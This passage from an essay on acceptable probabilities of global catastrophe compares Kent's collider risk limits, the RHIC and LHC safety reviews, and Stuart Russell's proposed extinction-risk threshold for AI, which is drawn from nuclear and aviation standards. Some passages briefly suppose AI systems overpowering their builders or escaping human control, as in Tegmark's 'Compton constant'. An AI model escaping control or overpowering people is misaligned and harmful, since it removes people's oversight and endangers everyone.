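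| Evidence and assumption | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths if the bound were the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, stars explode | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Supernovae, stars burn slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, gold, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold, RHIC's energy | no limit | up to 6 billion |

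Alvaro De Rújula, who led the panel at CERN, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. His objection would be fair if anyone had presented the 120 deaths as a forecast, but Kent uses the number only as an upper limit that the evidence does not lower. Kent defends the multiplication with two principles from risk analysis. First, sensible people dislike gambles, so they do not prefer a gamble on deaths to the same average number of deaths for certain. Second, N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. Together, these imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thinks RHIC would clearly never have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he guesses that most people would accept around ten deaths at most.

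For a numerical limit, Kent turned to Britain's National Radiological Protection Board and its guidelines for solid nuclear waste. The board wanted the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed group kept below 10⁻⁵ and reduced further until it was under 10⁻⁶. It also set a separate limit of 10⁻⁶ a year for unlikely natural events that could cause serious harm. The group usually numbered between a few people and a few hundred, and a typical event would kill fewer than ten. Kent summarises the policy as a ban on any risk above 10⁻⁶ a year of killing about five people. Spread over everyone alive, it becomes:

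10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

By this standard, the main supernova bound is about two million times too weak and the best lunar bound about 2,000 times too weak.

The calculation amounts to extending an F-N line with a slope of −1, which keeps expected deaths constant at 5 millionths of a death a year. Extending HSE's line for industrial sites in the same way gives a limit of about 10⁻¹² a year, because its starting point at Canvey Island permits 2,000 times as many expected deaths. Kent could have used chemical works as his benchmark instead of nuclear waste, which would have made his limit about 1,000 times looser.

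Kent says the board's figure applies to the most exposed individuals. If it limits only individual risk, a machine with a 10⁻⁶ yearly chance of killing everyone would meet it. Deriving 10⁻¹⁵ also requires the premise that the limit should tighten in proportion to the number of people killed. Kent's principle about N deaths supplies that premise, and his limit is hard to reject for anyone who accepts both the principle and the choice of nuclear waste as the comparison.

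The last step adds people who have not been born. Kent assumes a steady population of ten billion, lives of a hundred years and a billion more years on Earth:

10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁷ lives.

That is about 10⁷ times the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. Kent values future lives as much as present ones, and notes that the radiation board also required at least equal protection for people at any time in the future. But he calls the result controversial and admits that it is difficult to say who is harmed if those people never exist. He claims only that a respectable case can be made for a limit that low. The first version of Kent's paper, from September 2000, gives both figures but does not say that they are yearly.

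### Benefits, and whether anyone could meet the limit

The most obvious objection Kent considers is that he counts the harm of a catastrophe but ignores what the experiment might achieve. He calls this partly fair. It does not affect the argument about 120 deaths, because people who would refuse to kill 120 for the sake of RHIC have already taken its benefits into account. He concedes that it could undermine the 10⁻¹⁵ limit, since basic physics might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But RHIC's defenders had claimed that the risk was negligible, and an argument from benefits could show only that it was worth taking.

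Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, attempted the missing calculation in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and supposed that RHIC had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it each year. This gave an expected cost of $60 million a year, enough to turn a net gain into a net loss given the benefits he assumed.

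Almost every input to that calculation was a guess, and changing the inputs changes the result. Posner's probability is 50 times the upper bound that Dar and colleagues derived from supernovae. Using their bound instead, the expected cost would be only $1.2 million a year. But Posner priced extinction at less than 1% of the $82 quadrillion that results from multiplying Jones's value of a life by the number of people now alive. With that larger figure, even the supernova bound gives an expected cost of $164 million a year.

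Cost-benefit analysis also produces a very different limit from Kent's. Suppose a collider yields $50 million a year more than it costs to run. At Posner's price for extinction, it would pass with any risk below about 8 × 10⁻⁸ a year, some 80 million times Kent's limit. Posner's limit rises with the collider's benefits, while Kent takes his from a field where the regulator had already decided how much risk was tolerable.

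Another objection is that limits like 10⁻¹⁵ are utopian and would stop far more than colliders. Kent thought this objection premature. Regulators already worked with bounds of 10⁻⁶, and he saw no obvious reason why careful research could not lower the bound for a particular mechanism by many orders of magnitude. For RHIC, he suggested more theoretical work and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments. He accepted that some experiments might be delayed or never happen, and he promised to reconsider if someone gave specific examples of activities the policy would wrongly forbid.

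Häggström's estimate for crossing the street is close to such an example. On his figures, crossing the street would exceed the 10⁻²² limit, but not the 10⁻¹⁵ limit, if more than about one in 30,000 of the catastrophes it caused led to extinction. A defender of Kent could answer that he meant the limit to apply to identifiable mechanisms, such as strangelets, and not to every remote consequence of ordinary life. That defence would need a way to decide where one mechanism ends and another begins.

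Kent also considers the idea that a species, like a person, might reasonably prefer a richer life with some danger in it. He grants that this is arguable, but answers that policy counts lives because the value of preserving them seems to have wider and stronger support than most other values, and he sees no consensus on a different basis for policy.

The physicists' best reply, which falls outside the question Kent set himself, is that RHIC meets even the 10⁻²² limit by more than thirteen orders of magnitude if we trust the production model that gives 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Observation alone can't establish a bound anywhere near that low, so whether RHIC met the limit depends on how far one can trust the theory, including the chance of an error in the argument itself. Kent thought that theory and observation together might make a sufficient case, but he warned that they were not independent, because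 the observational bounds also rely on theoretical assumptions.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Dar and colleagues had already noticed that their method would work less well for CERN's next machine. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would collide lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy, and cosmic rays of that energy are much rarer. They calculated a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller. Applied to ten years of running, this factor raises 2 × 10⁻⁸ to about 1 in 1,000, which by Kent's rule would mean six million expected deaths. Dar and colleagues advised finding better limits or relying more on the theory of heavy-ion collisions.

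CERN's management commissioned a safety study, which concluded in 2003 that there was no basis for any conceivable threat. It commissioned a second review as the LHC neared completion. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) used new evidence on strangelets from RHIC, where measurements fitted a simple model in which the density of protons and neutrons in the collision falls as the energy rises. On that model, the LHC would be less likely than RHIC to produce strangelets. This replaced the weak astronomical bound with a theory that experiments had tested at a neighbouring energy.

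Ellis and colleagues compared the LHC's proton collisions with those caused by cosmic rays. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, which amounts to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. Counting every star in the visible universe brings the total to about 10³¹ programmes.

The physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had pointed out a flaw in part of this reasoning in a short 2005 paper in *Nature*. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so we would see a surviving Earth whether such disasters were rare or common. Tegmark and Bostrom looked instead at when the Earth formed. If disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster had time to strike. The Earth formed fairly late compared with other planets of its kind, so they concluded with 99.9% confidence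 that such catastrophes happen to a planet less than once in a billion years.

That bound on natural catastrophes is weak when applied to a single machine. If the Earth has received the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes in 4.5 billion years, one programme corresponds to about 45,000 years of cosmic rays. A natural rate of one catastrophe per billion years would then allow a risk of about 1 in 22,000 from the LHC. Evidence from other stars gives much tighter bounds and mostly avoids the problem, because we would survive to observe their destruction.

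Ruling out danger from black holes required evidence of that kind. According to Einstein's theory, the LHC could not make any, but some theories with extra dimensions of space allow it. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which no experiment has yet detected directly. If they did not evaporate, electrically charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and billions would have accumulated without visible harm. Neutral ones made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth, but slower ones made at the LHC might stay.

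Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore examined white dwarfs, the very dense remains of dead stars. If a black hole could consume the Earth quickly enough to matter, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs even faster, yet astronomers see white dwarfs that are billions of years old. In the remaining scenarios, a black hole would grow too slowly to cut short the Earth's natural lifetime. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, later applied the same method to a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy.

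### What rule the laboratories and courts applied

Neither laboratory published a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) quoted Jaffe's conclusion that there were "no credible mechanisms" for a catastrophe, and Ellis and colleagues concluded that the LHC's collisions posed no danger. In practice, both laboratories required that physicists find no believable way for the machine to cause a disaster. Officials at both discussed whether a risk below that of a large asteroid impact would be acceptable (Kent cites a Brookhaven memo from February 2000), but the panel's revised paper didn't adopt that test.

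Such a rule has an advantage over a numerical limit because physicists do not have to estimate the probability that a theory is wrong. It also leaves the decision to them. Kent wanted acceptable bounds to be agreed before an experiment was planned, and he wanted the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment. Four of the five members of CERN's 2008 review worked in its theory division, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the study of white dwarfs that the review relied on. CERN also helped to fund Kent's paper, so a physicist's ties to the laboratory did not determine their conclusions.

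The courts did not supply a number either. Walter Wagner, whose letter *Scientific American* had printed in 1999, sued with Luis Sancho in Hawaii in 2008 to halt American involvement in the LHC. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. In 2010, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because Wagner had shown only a speculative fear of harm and the United States did not control the machine. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in 2008. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint in 2010 and held that the size of the feared damage, even the destruction of the Earth, did not excuse a complainant from explaining how the experiments could cause it.

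## Limits carried over from nuclear plants, aircraft and asteroids

Kent started from rules for radioactive waste and tightened them in proportion to the number of people who could die. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI), argues more simply, without the scaling, that if society already limits the chance of a lesser disaster, its limit for human extinction should be at least as strict. He applies this to AI systems that could one day overpower the people who built them.

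### Russell's figure

In a late 2025 interview with the journalist Damian Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell said that if a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. By that standard, he thought AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. That December, he gave pretrial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids, and that people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

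Using the figure as a ceiling assumes only that the meltdown limit is about right, that extinction is worse than a meltdown, that AI's benefits are not large enough to justify a looser limit, and that the two figures measure the same kind of thing over the same period. The argument doesn't depend on the value of future generations, and it is compatible with much stricter limits, such as Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

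Neither statement explains why the limit for extinction should be only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. According to Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell estimates that the Chernobyl accident killed about 4,000 people and cost about a trillion dollars. Extinction would kill about two million times as many people. Scaling the meltdown limit of one in ten million a year in proportion to deaths, as Kent scaled his limit, would give an extinction limit of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. Russell's range is 20,000 to 200,000 times more lenient. It allows 8 to 82 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.0004 under the meltdown limit.

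Russell has given different estimates of how far AI exceeds the limit. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said the industry was off by a factor of 10 to 50 million, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He had just cited engineers at leading companies who put the chance of catastrophe at 60 or 70%. In a Munich talk described by Tanit Koch in *Germansplaining*, he compared a 1 in 10 risk with a limit of 1 in 100 million, a factor of ten million.

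Part of the problem is that these comparisons divide a probability for the whole future by a limit for one year. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023), a collection of base rates for AI risk, tallies 50-year, 10-year and single-event risks separately. Converting both figures to annual probabilities narrows the gap. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Spread evenly, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, which is one million to ten million times Russell's limits.

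Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and others see much less danger. Sarah Erfani, a professor at the University of Melbourne, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom" in the next five years. Russell testified that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk.

### What a meltdown limit covers

Nuclear regulators set separate targets for core damage and for a large release. In core damage, the fuel overheats and begins to melt, though the containment building may keep the radioactivity inside. In a large release, much of it escapes. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, the target for core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor in the United States and Japan, and 1 in 100,000 in France, Russia, Finland and Canada. The targets for a large release range from 1 in 100,000 in the United States and Japan to 1 in 10 million in France and Russia.

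Russell's 1 in 10 million matches the strictest targets for a large release, but no country on that list applies it to a meltdown. In the Munich talk, he put the accepted meltdown risk at 1 in a million. If we start from the listed core-damage targets and keep Russell's factor of 10 to 100, the limit for extinction is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

A defender of Russell could answer that a large release is the better comparison, because people who fear a meltdown are thinking of Chernobyl. They could also start from the European building standard in the same compilation, which limits the chance of failure to 1 in 10 million a year for structures such as grandstands and concert halls. Such a failure would kill far fewer people than extinction would.

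The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal was that a plant should add less than 0.1% to an individual's background risk of early death or cancer. Analysts used baselines for the 1980s to work out reactor figures, which regulators still use. Applying these figures to extinction therefore means applying a limit on individual risk.

The number of reactors also matters. About 440 power reactors operate worldwide. If each just met the American target, a core would melt somewhere about once every 23 years. If each just met the French target, there would be a large release about once every 23,000 years. Extinction would affect everyone whichever installation caused it, so the worldwide frequency is arguably the right basis for comparison. The French target, the strictest for nuclear plants, would then allow 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ large releases a year worldwide, and applying Russell's factor of 10 to 100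 would lower the limit for extinction only to between 4 in a million and 4 in 10 million a year.

The figure for one reactor is still the right comparison if the aim is to protect each person, because someone who lives beside one plant faces little danger from the other 439. But whoever uses it has to say what counts as one installation for AI. If a limit of 1 in 100 million a year applied to each system separately, a hundred systems could together reach 1 in a million a year.

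Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted in the three best-known accidents, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years, worse than even the American target. Those five reactors were old designs, so the record is weaker evidence about new ones, but it is a reason not to treat 1 in 10 million as a demonstrated level of safety.

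In Munich, Russell said that we accept the risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure most diseases could accept this argument and still want a looser limit for AI, because electricity from one reactor is a much smaller benefit. Russell would answer by pointing to the safeguards. He says that AI companies do not understand how their own systems work, so they cannot calculate the risk as a reactor designer can.

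### Flight hours and samples from Mars

Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Officials derived this limit from the record of earlier airliners, which had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, so officials set a target of one in ten million for all such failures together. They then divided it equally among an assumed hundred ways for an aircraft to fail catastrophically, which gives one in a billion for each.

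Russell's stricter limit is also one in a billion, but per year rather than per flight hour. An AI system in continuous service would run for 8,760 hours a year, so the aviation figure would allow it a risk of about 9 in a million a year, nearly 9,000 times Russell's limit. The aviation target for the whole aircraft is a hundred times looser still. A passenger's exposure also ends when the plane lands, whereas Russell told Whitworth that more powerful AI would be like a flight that never lands, with the whole world on board.

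Nobody set either the nuclear or the aviation figure by asking how bad it would be to lose everyone. We can see how much that matters by scaling each one so that extinction contributes the same expected deaths as the original accident:

| Precedent | Figure | Equivalent per year | Deaths assumed | Extinction limit with the same expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large release, United States | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | 10⁻⁵ | 4,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹² a year |
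| Large release, France and Russia | 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year | 10⁻⁷ | 4,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year |
| One type of airliner failure | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 200 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ a year |

The starting figures differ by up to a factor of 100, and so do the results. Every result is at least 200 times stricter than Russell's lowest limit, so the decision to scale the starting figures matters more than the choice of precedent.

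Russell also borrows a procedure from aviation that does not depend on any of these numbers. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development in September 2026, Russell replied that the industry needed a barrier across the track, which a company could pass only by showing that its system was safe. He said in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that makers of aeroplanes and medicines already work under that rule. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, but somebody still has to decide how much safety is enough.

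Samples from Mars are a closer precedent in one way, because the worst fear is that a Martian organism could spread across the Earth. Guidelines for these missions limit the chance of releasing an unsterilised particle into the Earth's environment to less than one in a million. The limit is per mission and covers any leak, even one that harms nobody. A leak could kill everyone only if Mars had life, the sample contained living organisms, and those organisms thrived on Earth and spread despite every attempt to contain them.

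If that chain of events had a one in a million chance after a leak, the rule would allow an extinction risk of only 10⁻¹² per mission. Quoting the rule as a one in a million limit on extinction makes it sound far more permissive than it is. Limiting the leak has an advantage because engineers can test containers and seals, while nobody can estimate the later steps with much confidence.

### Compton's three in a million

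Only one precedent was reportedly a limit on the destruction of humanity from the start, and it came from the fear of igniting the atmosphere. At Los Alamos in the 1940s, physicists considered whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and whether this would release enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, and that a reaction without limit was even less likely. They thought that reactions in clouds of steam from the oceans were less dangerous still.

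They did leave open a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way than they had allowed for. They ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström takes this as evidence that those in charge of the first test went ahead without knowing it was safe. The report was written a year after the July 1945 test, so it is only indirect evidence of what those in charge knew at the time.

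The report gives no probability of catastrophe, and Kent found nothing in it from which to derive one. The famous figure of three in a million comes from an interview that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the bomb project, gave to the novelist Pearl Buck for the *American Weekly* in 1959. According to Buck, Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than that, and the calculations came out slightly lower.

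In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, about Compton's figure for the probability of ignition. Bethe replied through a colleague that the 1946 analysis was definitive, and that one cannot meaningfully state a probability from it because the conditions for ignition cannot plausibly arise. He called the figure "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

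If Bethe was right, three in a million was worthless as an estimate of the risk, but it could still have been the highest risk Compton honestly thought he would accept. Kent thinks it probably was, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with everyone's life. Kent is inferring this from Compton's silence, and Compton died only three years after the article appeared. Buck's readers do not seem to have objected either, which is weak evidence that the number did not shock people in 1959.

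Taken at face value, the limit was for a single decision. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it allowed about 7,000 expected deaths, compared with the tens of millions the war had already killed. The same risk would build up over 300 years at Russell's looser limit, or 3,000 years at his stricter one. Using the limit today would require a benefit of comparable size and urgency. It would also mean accepting the judgement of one man in a secret wartime programme, on a figure that no surviving calculation supports.

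The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, whose work with Bostrom on colliders appeared in the previous section, wanted AI companies to repeat Compton's exercise before releasing all-powerful systems. His own calculation gave a 90% probability of an existential threat from highly advanced AI. The companies would calculate the Compton constant, which he and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology define as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control.

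The Compton constant estimates a risk but doesn't set a limit on it. If a company calculated 5%, it would still need to know whether 5% was acceptable, and by Buck's account Compton had settled that question first. The constant also measures loss of control, which could leave everyone alive, so a limit on deaths would be the wrong test for it. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell has asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, which would supply the missing limit.

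The historical figure of three in a million has changed in the retelling. The Ukrainian site dev.ua, drawing on the Guardian, says that Compton calculated odds slightly below 1 in 3 million, about a ninth of the original figure.

### Comparing a new risk with a natural one

Russell's testimony about asteroids contains a version of what Kent called "the argument of dominant risk". In the simplest version, a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks we already face. In a more careful version, it must be smaller than the natural risks we cannot avoid, and in the strictest, very small compared with them.

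Kent took large asteroids as the greatest natural extinction risk that anyone could estimate reasonably well. An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, a rate of 10⁻⁸ a year. Such an impact would probably cause mass extinctions, plausibly including our own, so Kent put the risk of human extinction at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year, the same range as Russell's. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 10⁻⁹ a year or, in the conservative version, far below that.

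Kent reports that many thoughtful people find it reasonable to accept a man-made risk of catastrophe if it is small compared with the natural risk, and that many equally thoughtful people find this irrational. He sides with the second group, because an unavoidable danger does not normally excuse someone who imposes an avoidable one on third parties. He imagines an industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never agreed to the risk. Nobody would accept the industry's defence that these deaths are negligible because everyone alive will very probably die within 120 years anyway.

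HSE comes close to accepting that defence for individual risk. Spread over the six billion people then alive, 10,000 deaths a year is an annual risk of about 1.7 in a million per person. That is only slightly above the level HSE treats as broadly acceptable, which is based on a comparison with background risk. Kent's example seems outrageous because we add up the deaths. Whether background risk can excuse a new risk therefore depends largely on whether the limit is meant to protect each person or to limit total deaths.

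The comparison with natural risk is better used as regulators use it, to judge when an added risk is too small to matter. They do not claim that natural risk entitles anyone to add as much again. HSE's boundary raises the average yearly risk of death by one ten-thousandth of its existing level, and the American nuclear goal allows an increase of one thousandth. Applied to an asteroid risk of 10⁻⁹ a year, these fractions give limits of 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹² a year, far stricter than Russell's.

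However, the result depends on which natural risk we start from. Toby Ord said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that his best guess for all natural extinction risks together is about 1 in 10,000 a century, with supervolcanoes the largest known source. He bases this on how long species last. It works out to about 1 in a million a year, or 100 to 1,000 times the asteroid risk. A thousandth of that yearly risk is 10⁻⁹, the stricter end of Russell's range, and a ten-thousandth is 10⁻¹⁰. At 10⁻¹⁰, ten years of an activity would cause about eight expected deaths, which is within the ten or so that Kent guessed most people would accept for RHIC. This seems to be the strongest case for a figure near Russell's, although Russell did not argue for it this way.

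Kent also objected that asteroid impacts are avoidable, since people were already considering ways to stop them. But no method proposed so far would deflect an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction, a point from Ord's book that appears in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. The risk from the largest asteroids may therefore still be unavoidable for now.

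But our estimate of the asteroid risk can fall even when we cannot deflect anything, because astronomers can remove a large asteroid from the total once they find it and work out that it will miss. According to Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection*, the estimated remaining risk from asteroid strikes had declined to 91 deaths a year, and a 2012 presentation by one scientist put it at 64, on track for 33 by 2030. Under the asteroid test, a successful sky survey would make a collider or an AI system less acceptable, although neither had become more dangerous. Comparison with asteroids can therefore show people how small a risk is, but it makes a poor legal limit.

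The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses existing dangers differently. In 2023 he said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, a threshold he called his "Faust parameter". As Häggström describes the reasoning, many other things threaten to wipe us out, and the hope that AI would save us from them is worth the 2%. This avoids Kent's objection, because the new risk would be taken to reduce the old ones, whereas running a collider does nothing to reduce the risk from asteroids. The argument depends on how large the other dangers are and how much AI would reduce them. Natural dangers can't justify anything close to 2%, since Ord's estimate of their risk over a whole century is 200 times smaller, so most of the danger that AI removed would have to be man-made.

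### Who agreed to the risk

Passengers accept the risk of flying when they buy a ticket. People who live near a reactor have less choice, but usually a regulator can refuse the licence and they can vote out the government. Nobody asked the public about the atomic test, and Russell objects that AI developers aren't asking either. In the interview with Whitworth, he asked who gives them the right to make the human race go extinct "without asking us". In Bove (2026), *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, he calls it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone on Earth.

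Even the people who run the companies may not be choosing the risk freely. Russell believes each of them wants to stop but can't do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would replace its chief executive. According to Gilman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else did. An electricity company can decide against building a reactor without its rivals' reactors putting it out of business.

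Consent is hard to define for a risk that everyone shares. Häggström starts from informed consent in medicine, where a patient can refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has pointed out that giving every affected person a veto would amount to a ban on all projects that affect many people, and that anything less leaves some people unable to opt out. Häggström concludes that medical consent does not fit shared risks, and asks instead for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

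His proposal would bring AI closer to the way democracies license reactors, where a limit has some authority because the public can change it. Without that public control, a figure copied from the nuclear industry lacks the process that made it acceptable. But most people live outside the few countries where the leading AI companies work, and they would bear the same risk without a vote on it.

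## Limits that count the generations who would never live

People who have not been born cannot vote on a risk in any country, and the limits Russell borrowed from nuclear and aviation rules give their lives no weight. On an impersonal view, it is a loss if good lives that people would otherwise have lived never happen, even though nobody suffers it. Counting those lives makes a limit at least thousands of times stricter, and usually millions of times.

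### From two wars to 10¹⁶ lives

The argument usually starts from a comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

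Counting deaths supports the majority view. A war that killed 99% of the 8.2 billion people alive would leave 82 million survivors, and killing them too would raise the death toll by only 1%. HSE's line, extended that far, would set almost the same limit for both wars.

Parfit's reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. He thought this should move both utilitarians, who care about total happiness, and people who care more about science, art and moral progress, since most of what humanity could achieve may lie ahead. Beckstead, Singer and Wage later made the same case. They agree that billions of painful deaths would be very bad, but think the absence of future generations would be by far the worst thing about extinction.

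All of this assumes that the survivors of the smaller war would rebuild. An article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explicitly assumes that humanity would have a good chance of recovering from a disaster that didn't kill everyone. But if the survivors each had only as many children as they would have had without the war, every later generation would be a hundredth of its expected size. The war that killed 99% of people would then also prevent 99% of future lives.

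Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, argue that preventing extinction does not stand out in standard population models, where future numbers depend directly on present ones. If those models were right, every road death would also remove a share of the future population. Extinction would then be worse than road deaths only in proportion to the number of people killed, and an extended F-N line would not move. Over a billion years, though, land and resources seem likely to limit the population more than the number of survivors of one war, which favours Parfit's view.

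In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that extinction would prevent about 500 trillion future lives if humanity would otherwise last ten million years, roughly as long as a successful species does. By that measure, according to the IEET article, the stakes of extinction are a million times greater than those of a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost of protecting those future people from asteroids. He assumed that the chance of an extinction-level impact over a century is one in a million, and that a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids would halve it. He also assumed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did, with a population of ten billion. The system would then save eight billion expected years of life at $2.50 each.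 By comparison, Jones's $10 million for an American life is $250,000 a year for someone with 40 years left.

If we count only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the same system saves 4,100 expected lives at about $4.9 million each. It still passes at the American price, but by a factor of two instead of 100,000.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, assumed a smaller population over a longer time, with one billion people on Earth for a billion years. If each person lives a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. He also gave figures for a future in space of 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁵⁴ years if most minds ran on computers.

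### What a population figure does to a limit

If a regulator allows one expected life lost per year or per decision, the limit on the probability of extinction is one divided by the number of lives at stake.

| Lives at stake | Number | Expected lives lost at a 1 in a million risk | Limit that allows one expected life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8.2 × 10⁹ | 8,200 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
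| Matheny, 1.6 million years | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 160 million | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Sagan, ten million years | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 500 million | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Bostrom, a billion years on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, biological lives in space | 10³² | 10²⁶ | 10⁻³² |
| Bostrom, minds on computers | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁶ | 10⁻⁵² |

Replacing Bostrom's figure for a billion years on Earth with Kent's 10¹⁷ lives would make the limit ten times stricter. The gap between the figures for space and those for Earth is larger than the gap between any two of the safety rules discussed so far, and the space figures depend on guesses about technology that nobody has built. The rows for Earth assume only that people go on living roughly as they do now and that no other disaster cuts the future short.

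Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb rather than a limit based on these numbers. The rule, which he named maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under maxipok, a new risk is acceptable if taking it lowers the other existential risks by at least as much. The number of future lives doesn't affect that comparison because it multiplies both sides.

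The number of future lives also cancels when an activity benefits every later generation. Suppose a technology brings the whole future forward by one year, and civilisation then lasts a billion years. The gain is about a billionth of the future, so it is worth a one-time risk of up to a billionth, whether the future holds 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵². Bostrom made an equivalent calculation in 2003 and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

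A lasting improvement in how well people live could justify far more risk. If an action made every surviving future 1% better, a plain expected-value calculation would allow a risk of almost 1%. Maxipok rules this out by treating all futures without a catastrophe as about equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research group Forethought, challenges that assumption. It argues that several groups may divide the future's resources between them, so the future could turn out partly good, and that humanity's values and institutions might be permanently set this century.

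Counting future generations leads to limits like 10⁻¹⁶ only when an activity's benefits end with the people who enjoy them now, as with a cheaper consumer product. For a technology that changes the whole future, the limit depends on how large and how permanent the change would be, which is much harder to estimate than the size of a population.

### Tonn's three obligations

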